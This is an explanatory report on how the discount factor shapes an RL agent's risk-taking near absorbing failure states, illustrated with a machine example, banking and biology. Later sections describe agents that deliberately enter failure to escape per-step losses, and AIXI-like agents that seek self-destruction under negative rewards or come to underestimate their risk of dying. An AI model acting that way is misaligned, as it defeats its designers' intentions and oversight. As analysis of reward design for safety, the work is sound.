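# Absorbing failure states in reinforcement learning: how the discount factor changes optimal risk-taking

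## What are an absorbing failure state and a discount factor?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it has to weigh an action's immediate reward against its effect on later rewards. Some actions can lead to an absorbing failure state, a bad state that the agent can never leave, such as being a machine that has broken beyond repair. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay, so it determines how much the future rewards lost through failure affect the agent's choice.

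### A machine with two speeds

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. At every step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether this holds depends on how the modeller describes the state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that observes one camera image but not its velocity. Two identical images can then lead to different next states, so the image alone is not enough to serve as the state.

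The example used throughout this report is a machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can run it at normal speed, which yields a reward r per step and never breaks it, or at high speed, which yields r + g per step but breaks it permanently with probability p. A broken machine yields no reward. The example uses r = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.05, so high speed doubles the reward but has a 5% chance of breaking the machine at each step. If wear raised this risk over time, the state would have to include the amount of wear.

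This machine's failure is permanent, unlike the failures in many textbook examples. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes a robot that collects cans and may run down its battery while searching. If that happens, the robot loses a fixed 3 units of reward, and someone then rescues it, recharges it and lets it carry on. When the machine breaks, it loses all the reward it would still have produced.

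A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent has a choice only while the machine works, so the only two policies without randomness are to always run at normal speed and to always run at high speed. Comparing these two is enough to find an optimal policy. A finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, and at least one optimal policy involves no randomness.

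### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.35. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discounted sum of rewards is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1−γ).

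Because outcomes are random, the agent maximises the expected return. This makes it risk-neutral, so it values a certain return of 10 the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing. If it avoids a dangerous action, it does so because another action has a higher expected return, not because it dislikes uncertainty.

The discount factor γ can represent a real feature of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list a preference for early rewards, as with money that earns interest, and the chance that an outside event stops the process at any step. In many applications neither is present and the designer simply picks γ, but the choice still changes which policy is best.

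The value function V gives the expected return from each state, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible from there on. Another name for V is the continuation value, since it measures what the agent can still collect. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state and a is an action. The expected immediate reward of that action is r(s, a), P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state. The sum over all possible next states gives the average value of the state the agent reaches. The factor γ appears once because that value begins one step later, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. If the values on the right-hand side are correct, the agent can find the best action over an endless future by comparing its options just one step ahead.

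For the machine, write V for the value of the working state. The broken state is worth zero, which leaves one equation with one unknown:

V = max { r + γV , r + g + γ(1−p)V }

The first entry is for normal speed and the second is for high speed. With γ = 0.9, always running at normal speed is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Always running at high speed is worth the V that solves V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, which is about 13.8. Substituting 13.8 into both entries confirms that high speed is optimal, because one step at normal speed followed by high speed gives 1 + 0.9 × 13.8 = 13.4, which is less than 13.8. The agent should therefore accept the risk at this discount factor. The reward function does not penalise failure, so failure lowers the value only through the factor (1−p), which is absent from the first entry.

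Exact solutions like this one require known probabilities and a small number of states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and learning algorithms can only approximate the values in tasks of that size.

### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

A constant reward of 1 per step has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as an undiscounted reward of 1 per step for 1/(1−γ) steps. This makes 1/(1−γ) a convenient measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Many authors call it the effective horizon, but definitions of that term vary. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps needed to accumulate half of the total discount weight, about ln 2/ln(1/γ). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) lets the user choose a threshold and counts the steps until the remaining weight falls to it. The table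 gives all three measures, with a threshold of 1% for the last.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

The measures differ by a roughly constant factor once γ is near 1, so the choice between them matters little for comparisons. In this report, effective horizon means 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the horizon by ten, from 100 steps to 1,000. The horizon in real time depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, it is about ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second and more than three months for a firm that makes one decision a day.

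Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a large enough delayed reward can overcome the discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its weight, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance still outweighs an immediate reward of 100. The paper expresses discounting through a time constant τ, with γ = exp(−1/τ). For γ = 0.99, τ is about 99.5 steps, nearly the same as the effective horizon.

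### Failure before it happens

A state is absorbing if every action in it leads back to the same state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the end of any task as entry into an absorbing state that yields zero reward forever, so that one formula for the return covers both tasks that end and those that continue indefinitely. An absorbing failure state is one that the designer wants the agent to avoid.

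Avoiding a failure state can require foresight. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) illustrate this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* with a car whose agent controls only the accelerator and the brake. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit anyone yet, but the agent can no longer prevent the collision.

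A doomed state is one in which failure has not yet happened but has become unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues call it "irrecoverable", and others use "unviable state" or "dead end". "Dead end" is also used for states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. The decisive mistake, driving too fast towards the pedestrian, comes before the failure, so discounting reduces the weight of the loss at the moment of the mistake. For the car, the gap between mistake and failure is short, because an agent that looks ahead as far as its stopping time can always detect the danger.

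The complementary notion is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. It comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with keeping a system within bounds. Massiani and colleagues use the kernel to explain why a rule against stepping into failure on the next move is too weak. An agent can obey that rule and still reach a state where no permitted action remains. A rule that keeps the agent inside the kernel always leaves it at least one permitted action.

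The machine's working state is in the viability kernel because normal speed never breaks the machine. Membership in the kernel shows only that a safe policy exists, so the state remains in the kernel even if the agent always chooses high speed and is certain to break the machine eventually.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the viability kernel strictly, requiring that some policy avoid failure with probability one. If the machine has a background hazard h, a small chance of breaking at each step that no action can remove, it will eventually break however small h is, so the kernel is empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition that requires survival with high probability over a finite number of steps. With h = 0.001, a machine at normal speed survives 100 steps with a probability of about 90%, so it meets this definition if the allowed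 failure risk over those steps is 10%.

### Failure, success and running out of time

The mathematics also represents success as zero reward forever after. A robot that has escaped from a maze and a robot that has fallen down a shaft can enter the same absorbing state, and only the rewards collected on the way in distinguish them. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used toolkit Gymnasium, likewise classifies both task success and task failure as "termination".

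A time limit set by the experimenter does not end the task itself. Researchers often stop a simulation after, say, 1,000 steps and restart it just to give the agent more varied experience. The state where the simulation stopped still has a future, and its value is generally not zero. Gymnasium calls such a stop "truncation". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the toolkit began to report truncation and termination separately because many users had treated them as identical, which trains the agent as if no reward could follow the cut-off.

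Some time limits are part of the task, as in a timed match. No reward can follow the limit, so the agent needs to know how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-state example. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, when no time is left for the trap's penalties. In the paper's experiments with a simulated hopping robot, agents that could observe the remaining time learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance, since a fall at that point could not reduce their later reward.

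### Conventions and three ways to treat failure

Published formulas differ in when they count the reward and the penalty, and the differences change the results by factors of γ. The formulas from here on use one set of rules:

- The agent receives an action's reward at once, even on the step that breaks the machine.
- Failure takes effect on the next step, so its consequences carry a factor γ.
- If the designer has set a failure penalty K, the agent pays it once, on entering the failure state.
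- The failure state is worth zero afterwards.

Under these rules, one step at high speed is worth r + g + γ[(1−p)V − pK]. Setting K = 0 gives the earlier equation.

Massiani and colleagues likewise apply the penalty once and discount it by the time until failure. Thomas and colleagues instead apply a penalty C at every step spent in the failure state, which adds up to C/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, their C = 1 corresponds to K = 100, so penalty figures from different papers are comparable only after conversion.

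One of three broad options for a designer who worries about failure is to leave the reward alone and rely on failure ending the flow of rewards. This can discourage failure even when nobody intended it to. For example, common simulated walking tasks give a constant bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed that bonus from their experiments because it implicitly encoded the safety goal.

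Another option is to assign failure a penalty K, which the agent weighs against the reward it can gain. The remaining option is to impose a limit. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward subject to a cap on a separate quantity, such as the probability of failure. A stricter limit permits only policies that stay inside the viability kernel.

*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) distinguishes limits of this kind from absorbing failure. A limit narrows the set of permitted strategies but leaves payoffs defined for every possible history. After an absorbing failure, according to the paper, there is no further decision problem for a payoff to belong to. Assigning the failure state a value of zero is a modelling choice that puts a number where no payoff is defined, which allows the forfeited future and a penalty K to appear in the same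 sum.

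## Why does failure cost something when the reward function gives it no penalty?

A broken machine receives no further reward, so any action that might break it puts its future reward at risk. An agent that maximises expected return takes this loss into account even if the designer set no penalty for breakage. A few lines of algebra give the size of the loss, which depends strongly on the discount factor.

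### The break-even condition

Suppose the agent always runs the machine at normal speed. It earns r at every step, so the working machine has a continuation value of V = r/(1−γ). Now suppose it considers running at high speed for one step and at normal speed ever after. The two options are worth:

- normal speed: r + γV
- one step at high speed: r + g + γ[(1−p)V − pK]

Subtracting one from the other cancels r and γV. Normal speed is at least as good when

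g ≤ γp(V + K) = γp[r/(1−γ) + K]

This comparison settles the whole policy, because the agent faces the same choice at every step for as long as the machine works.

The left-hand side is the extra reward from one step at high speed. On the right, p is the chance that this step breaks the machine, r/(1−γ) is the discounted reward a working machine would still have earned, and K is any penalty the designer adds. The factor γ appears because the loss begins one step later. With K = 0, the right-hand side is γpr/(1−γ), the expected loss of future reward. This loss affects the agent's choice even though it appears nowhere in the reward function.

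For the machine with r = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.05, the expected loss of future reward from a step at high speed is 0.45 at γ = 0.9. This is less than the gain of 1, so high speed is optimal, which agrees with the direct calculation. At γ = 0.99 the expected loss is 4.95, so normal speed is optimal. With the same risks and rewards, the optimal speed switches at γ = 20/21, or about 0.952, where the effective horizon is 21 steps.

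Solving for p with K = 0 gives the break-even risk, the failure probability at which the two speeds are equally good:

p* = g(1−γ)/(γr)

With r = 1 and a smaller gain of g = 0.5, the agent accepts up to a 50% chance of destroying the machine in exchange for 50% more reward when γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 it accepts up to 5.6%, at γ = 0.99 about 0.5%, and at γ = 0.999 about 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. Once γ is near 1, making the horizon ten times as long cuts the acceptable risk to about a tenth. Rewards affect this risk only through the ratio of g to r, so doubling all rewards doesn't change it.

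### Lost future and written penalty

The discount factor affects a penalty written into the reward function quite differently. Suppose the safe action is to leave the machine idle, which gives no reward, while the risky action gives reward g and may cause failure on the next step. Idling provides no future reward that failure could take away, so only the penalty K can deter the agent, and the break-even risk is g/(γK). The table compares this case with the earlier one, with g = 0.5 in both.

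| γ | Break-even risk, lost future only (r = 1, K = 0) | Break-even risk, penalty only (r = 0, K = 100) | Break-even risk, both (r = 1, K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0098 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.0056 | 0.0051 |
| 0.99 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.00046 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the break-even risk by a factor of about 110 when failure only ends future rewards, and by about 10% when it only brings the penalty. The 10% drop occurs only because the penalty arrives one step later. When failure does both, the two losses are equal at an effective horizon of K/r steps, here 100. The penalty accounts for almost all of the agent's caution at much shorter horizons and very little of it at much longer ones.

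Most learning programs set the value after termination to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this choice is not neutral. If every reward is positive, zero is lower than the value of any state in which the task continues, so the agent learns to avoid ending the task. This bias helps when the ending is a failure, but it can also lead the agent to put off finishing a task successfully.

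Some robotics researchers use the loss of future reward in place of a penalty. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", describes a method for training legged robots with limits on their behaviour. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm cuts off its future reward with a probability that rises with the size of the violation. The simulated robot keeps moving, and only the reward that the algorithm counts is reduced. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to catching and steadying tumbling objects. The cut-off probability can reach 1 for hard limits but stays lower for soft ones, so that the agent can make a mistake, recover and learn from it.

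*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor by exp(−λc), where c is the total violation at that step and λ sets the severity. With γ = 0.99 and λc = 0.05 at every step, the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to 17. A violation reduces the agent's discounted future reward, so the loss grows automatically if the task becomes more rewarding.

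Losing future rewards can also outweigh a clear advantage in immediate reward. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies a risk-neutral agent that moves away from an absorbing catastrophe when it gains and towards it when it loses. In one example, the safe action gains 1 unit, while the risky action gains 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal policy still takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. Part of the deterrent in this example is an explicit penalty, because Chen gives the catastrophe a value of −100. Far from danger, the agent's continuation value is at most 5.1/0.05 = 102, so the penalty makes up at least about half of the total loss from failure.

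### Failure that arrives late

Suppose a step at high speed does not break the machine at once but cracks a bearing with probability p, and the machine stops d steps later. If the agent runs at high speed once and then returns to normal speed, the expected loss is

γᵈp[r/(1−γ) + K]

If the machine stops d steps after the risky action, γᵈ replaces γ in the expected loss from failure. For d = 50, this factor is about 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and 0.605 at γ = 0.99. With r = 1, p = 0.05 and K = 0, the delay reduces the expected loss from 4.95 to 3.03 at γ = 0.99, and from 0.45 to 0.003 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, even the certain loss of the machine 50 steps from now reduces the agent's expected return by only 0.05, so the agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 0.5. An explicit penalty shrinks by the same factor if the reward function applies it only when the machine stops.

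If the agent cannot detect the crack, it has even less reason to be cautious when it runs fast repeatedly. Its earlier fast steps may already have ruined the machine, in which case another does no further harm, so each additional fast step adds less to the expected loss. At γ = 0.99, with d = 50 and p = 0.05, a single fast step is worthwhile only if it brings in at least 3.03 extra reward, while running fast permanently is worthwhile at just 1.03 extra per step. The two thresholds would be the same if failure were immediate.

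Discounting can also make it optimal never to finish a task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. Each step costs one more than the number of the robot's current position, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, walking has the lower total cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs 11.4, so the optimal plan never reaches the goal. Walking is optimal only if the discount factor is above about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that discounting is dangerous in robotics, where real costs such as time and energy do not shrink with delay.

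### When the task has a last step

In a task of fixed length, an agent has less future reward to lose through failure as the end approaches. Without discounting (γ = 1) or a failure penalty, an agent with n steps left should choose normal speed only if g ≤ pVₙ₋₁, where Vₙ₋₁ is the value of a working machine with n − 1 steps left. On the last step no future reward remains (V₀ = 0), so any positive gain justifies the risk of failure, however high.

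The optimal schedule can be found by working backwards from the end. With r = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.05, normal speed is optimal only if the remaining steps are worth at least 20. Running fast for the last n steps is worth 40(1 − 0.95ⁿ), which first exceeds 20 at n = 14. In a task of 100 steps, the agent should run at normal speed for 86 steps and at high speed for the last 14. It has a 51% chance of breaking the machine during those last 14 steps. This plan earns 106.5 on average, compared with 100 for normal speed throughout and about 40 for high speed throughout.

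An explicit penalty does not shrink in this way. If the penalty K is at least 20, the expected penalty pK is at least as large as the gain, and normal speed is optimal up to and including the last step. This holds only if the penalty still applies when the machine breaks on the final step. The simulated hopping robots that learned to dive forward just before their time limit had no such penalty.

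Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* for an agent that must stop as soon as its budget reaches zero. They split the value of a policy into the expected reward of the current step and a survival term, which averages the value of the remaining steps over the outcomes in which the agent still has some budget left. They call the objective "ostensibly risk neutral" because nobody has instructed the agent to be careful. The agent's caution comes from the survival term, which is zero on the last step.

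### What the formula assumes

Losing future reward deters the agent only if that reward would have been positive. If r is negative, failure benefits the agent by ending a stream of losses. Part of a reward function can have this effect even when the total is positive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the problem for a robot trained with the cut-off method, whose reward includes deductions for heavy power use and jerky movement. Exceeding a limit raises the chance of a cut-off, which shrinks those deductions along with the rest of the reward, so the unwanted behaviour is penalised less. The paper solves this by formulating the reward so that it is always positive.

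The formula also assumes that each risk brings a gain that lasts one step, while failure is permanent. If a single gamble could raise the reward permanently, the gain would also grow with the agent's horizon.

Finally, the agent has to know p and V. At γ = 0.999 the break-even risk in the example is one in 2,000. An agent needs thousands of trials to measure a probability that small, and its first failure ends the trials.

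### The same arithmetic in banking, insurance and biology

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, derive the condition for a bank. A prudent bank earns a profit of π_P per period. A bank that gambles with its depositors' money expects a higher profit, π_G, but loses its licence with probability 1−θ. If δ is the discount factor, the bank stays prudent when

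π_G − π_P ≤ (1−θ)δ · π_P/(1−δ)

This is the machine's condition with K = 0. Economists call the future profits a bank loses if it fails its "franchise value". Competition for deposits lowers π_P, which reduces the franchise value and makes gambling more attractive.

Their analysis of capital requirements shows that a requirement can either discourage or encourage gambling. A bank that has to invest its own capital loses that capital when a gamble fails, much as if it paid a penalty K. But capital is expensive to hold, so the requirement also lowers profits in every later period. This reduces the bank's franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing. If the bank is sufficiently far-sighted, this second effect is larger, and a stricter requirement makes gambling more attractive.

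The evidence from real banks is mixed. Hellmann and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Michael Keeley that linked stronger competition in the United States to lower franchise values and more bank failures in the 1980s. But in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) studied a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that those with higher franchise value had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. In De Nicolò's theoretical models, banks still have an incentive to protect a valuable franchise, but more valuable banks aren't necessarily safer. The formula predicts more caution from a more valuable bank only if the gain from gambling and the chance of failure stay the same. A government guarantee, for example, can raise both the bank's value and the gain from gambling.

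Insurance mathematicians have studied a related problem since 1957, when Bruno de Finetti proposed that a company should maximise its expected discounted dividends until ruin (*The W,Z scale functions kit for first passage problems*, 2017). Every payment to shareholders leaves the company with less money to absorb losses. In the standard version, the company's surplus grows by μ per unit of time on average, with random fluctuations, and the best policy is to pay out any surplus above a fixed barrier. Bodnariu, Engler and Rodosthenous prove in *Outrunning the Omega Clock* (2026) that this barrier falls as the discount rate ρ rises, so less patient owners keep a smaller reserve. At the barrier, the company is worth μ/ρ, the continuous-time counterpart of r/(1−γ).

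The barrier rises slowly as the discount rate ρ falls. If μ and the variance of the fluctuations are both 1 per unit of time, the formula gives a barrier of 2.8 for ρ = 0.1, 5.3 for ρ = 0.01 and 7.6 for ρ = 0.001. Other versions of the problem add a fixed penalty at ruin. *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty* (2021) discounts that penalty at a different rate from the dividends, so a plan that is optimal today may no longer be optimal later.

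The corresponding idea in biology is the asset-protection principle, which Clark proposed for animals that must feed where predators hunt. The asset is the animal's expected future reproduction. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, a study of yellow-necked mice, summarises the prediction that animals with more reproduction ahead of them should be more cautious because they have more to lose. According to the review *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* (2004), predation risk can be the largest cost of feeding. Biologists can measure this cost by the food an animal leaves behind in a dangerous place, which indicates the gain at which the risk stops being worthwhile.

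Clark's model also predicts that animals accept more risk late in the feeding season, when less time remains, much as the agent speeds up the machine near the last step. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, got the same results from a simple model of young salmon. But the best seasonal pattern changed when the model used realistic data on growth and food supply. If food was scarce in midsummer, the fish did better by feeding more in spring.

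*Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* (Poon and Crampton, 2026) tested the principle on the sand knifefish, an Amazonian fish that lives for two years, breeds only near the end of its life and hides from predators on moonlit nights. The experiment used 23 adults and 21 juveniles kept under artificial moonlight. On full-moon nights, adults in poor condition stayed active longer than adults in good condition, while condition made no detectable difference among juveniles. This fits the principle, since a thin adult can expect fewer offspring and has little time to recover. But a thin fish also gains more from each meal, so poor condition both lowers V and raises g in the formula, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

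## When does a more patient agent take more risk?

In the machine example, patience makes the agent careful because a step at high speed brings extra reward only once, while a breakdown lasts forever. If the gain is also permanent, or if every step of operation incurs a penalty, a higher discount factor can make the agent accept a risk of permanent failure that it would otherwise refuse.

### A single gamble with a lasting gain

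Suppose the machine has only its normal speed and the agent can rebuild it once. The work costs c immediately and destroys the machine with probability q. If it succeeds, the machine yields R instead of r at every later step. The two options are worth:

- no rebuild: r + γr/(1−γ)
- rebuild: r − c + γ(1−q)R/(1−γ)

The agent should therefore rebuild when

γ/(1−γ) · [(1−q)R − r] > c

The bracket is the expected change in reward at each later step, with a destroyed machine earning zero. The factor γ/(1−γ) is the total discounted weight of those steps, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The cost c is not multiplied by this factor because the agent incurs it only once, at the start.

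Take r = 1, R = 2, q = 0.3 and c = 4. A successful rebuild doubles the reward, but three rebuilds in ten destroy the machine, so the expected reward per later step rises from 1 to 1.4. The discounted gain of 0.4 per step exceeds c only if γ/(1−γ) is above 10, so γ must be above 10/11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 the total gain is worth 3.6, less than c, and the agent does not rebuild. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 39.6, and the agent accepts a 30% chance of permanent failure. It has no reason to wait, since postponing a worthwhile rebuild only discounts its benefit.

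Solving for q gives the break-even risk:

q* = 1 − r/R − c(1−γ)/(γR)

With these rewards and costs, an agent with γ = 0.8 or less refuses even a rebuild that cannot fail. The break-even risk is 28% at γ = 0.9 and 48% at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 50% as γ approaches 1. Above 50%, the rebuild lowers the expected reward per later step, so it is not worthwhile at any γ.

A failure penalty K adds γqK to the expected loss from the gamble. With K = 100, the agent starts to accept the gamble at γ = 0.988 instead of 0.909, or at an effective horizon of 85 steps instead of 11. The penalty raises the threshold, but a sufficiently patient agent still accepts because the gain keeps growing with the horizon and the penalty does not.

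### Patience magnifies whatever lasts

The same test applies to the rebuild and to high speed. Let x be the immediate change in reward from a risky action, and let y be the expected change at every later step. Without a failure penalty, the action is worthwhile when

x + γ/(1−γ) · y > 0

A higher γ gives more weight to y, whether y is a loss or a gain. For one step at high speed, x is the gain g and y is −pr, where p is the chance of a breakdown and r is the reward it would end. A more patient agent therefore has less reason to choose high speed. For the rebuild, x is −c and y is positive, so a more patient agent has more reason to choose it. If the rebuild were free, x would be zero and patience would not affect the decision. The agent would accept any risk below 50% at every γ above zero.

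If each choice were offered separately, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would run the machine at high speed and refuse the rebuild, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would do the opposite. The second agent is not more reckless, because it has a 70% chance of owning a machine that never breaks. The first refuses a single 30% risk but runs up the same risk in seven steps at high speed, and it is certain to break its machine eventually.

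Some gambles permanently increase both reward and danger. Suppose converting a machine reduces the reward by 2 once, cannot fail, and leaves the machine permanently at high speed, with a reward of 2 per step and a 5% chance of breaking at each step. For about 14 steps, the converted machine's expected reward is higher than the 1 per step it would earn without conversion. After that it is lower, because the machine has probably broken. An agent with a γ below about 0.72 refuses because it discounts the early gains too heavily for them to make up for the initial loss. Above about 0.94, the agent refuses because it gives too much weight to the later, lower rewards. Only agents between these values accept, so as γ rises, the agent first becomes willing to take the risk and then refuses it again.

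### When every step costs the agent something

Many reward functions charge the agent for each step, for example to make it finish quickly. An agent that loses 1 per step forever has a continuation value of −1/(1−γ). Suppose it can escape these losses at any time by entering the failure state and paying a penalty K. Staying costs 1/(1−γ), while leaving costs 1 for the current step and γK for the penalty. The agent leaves when

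K < 1/(1−γ)

The penalty deters the agent from failing only if it exceeds the losses over one effective horizon. A penalty of 50 is enough at γ = 0.9, where the discounted losses add up to 10, but not at γ = 0.99, where they add up to 100. The threshold is γ = 0.98. If a designer tests the penalty at γ = 0.9 and then raises γ above 0.98, hoping for better planning, the agent will fail on purpose.

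A reachable goal can remove this incentive if it is close enough. Suppose reaching the goal ends the losses without a penalty. At γ = 0.99, walking to a goal 40 steps away gives a total discounted loss of 33.1, while failing immediately gives 50.5, so the agent walks. If the goal is 100 steps away, walking gives a loss of 63.4, so the agent prefers to fail. At γ = 0.9, the longer walk gives a loss of just under 10 and immediate failure gives 46, so the less patient agent does not choose to fail.

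Georgiev and colleagues describe a robot on a line that faces a similar choice and walks to its goal only if γ is high enough. In both cases, a patient agent accepts a large penalty now to end a stream of small ones. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the exit is a success or a failure, which can't be determined from the per-step rewards.

Massiani and colleagues analyse an example in which a longer horizon first helps and then harms. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where its reward is zero. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. From the near edge, the robot needs five units of time to reach the far end and one to hit the ground. Their formula gives the smallest penalty that keeps it on the shelf for each time constant τ, the paper's measure of the horizon:

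| Time constant τ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 |

At τ = 0.2 the penalty must be large because it comes after the fall, when discounting has removed most of its weight. A longer horizon preserves more of that weight, but it also gives more weight to the unpleasant drive across the shelf. A penalty of 5.2 is therefore enough at τ = 1 but too small at τ = 0.2 and τ = 10. At long horizons the required penalty never rises above 6, because the drive ends after five units of time. For an agent whose losses never end, the required penalty grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

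### Death in universal agents

If failure carries no penalty, the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids failure, however patient it is. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for idealised agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but the paper uses it to study how very capable reward maximisers might behave in general, and warns that real agents may differ.

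AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that every policy then has the same value as it would if death were an absorbing state with zero reward. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even though its model doesn't explicitly assign death a value.

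Their two main results concern an agent that already knows how its environment works:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as another action has a positive value.
- If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range to between −1 and 0 and makes death the best outcome, because its value stays at zero while every other value falls. A designer can prevent this reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

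These proofs correspond to K = 0 in the condition above, which then holds for any γ, so even a short-sighted agent leaves. The agent's patience begins to matter once dying carries a penalty. The two theorems also cover only actions that are certain to kill the agent. If an action only risks death, a positive reward range does not guarantee that the agent avoids it, as the example of the machine at high speed shows.

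Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, rather than improve itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is difficult to design.

Martin and colleagues also show how survival can make a learning agent underestimate danger. Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that high speed has a 5% chance of breaking the machine at each step and that it has no chance of doing so. After 50 fast steps without a breakdown, the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of no risk. A breakdown would show that the risk is real, but it would also kill the agent, which could then learn nothing from it. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course of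 action it follows, even if the true risk never changes. It can still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Such an agent can take more risks over time even if its discount factor stays the same.

### Why adding a constant can change behaviour

Suppose a designer adds a constant b to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every policy by b/(1−γ), so the best policy stays the best. If a run ends after T steps, the addition is worth only

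b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

This amount depends on T. At γ = 0.99, it is 9.6b for a run of 10 steps, 63b for 100 steps and 100b for a run that never ends. A positive constant therefore rewards the agent for keeping the task going, and a negative one for ending it. The effect is much weaker for an impatient agent. At γ = 0.5, the amount for 10 steps is already 99.9% of the amount for an endless run.

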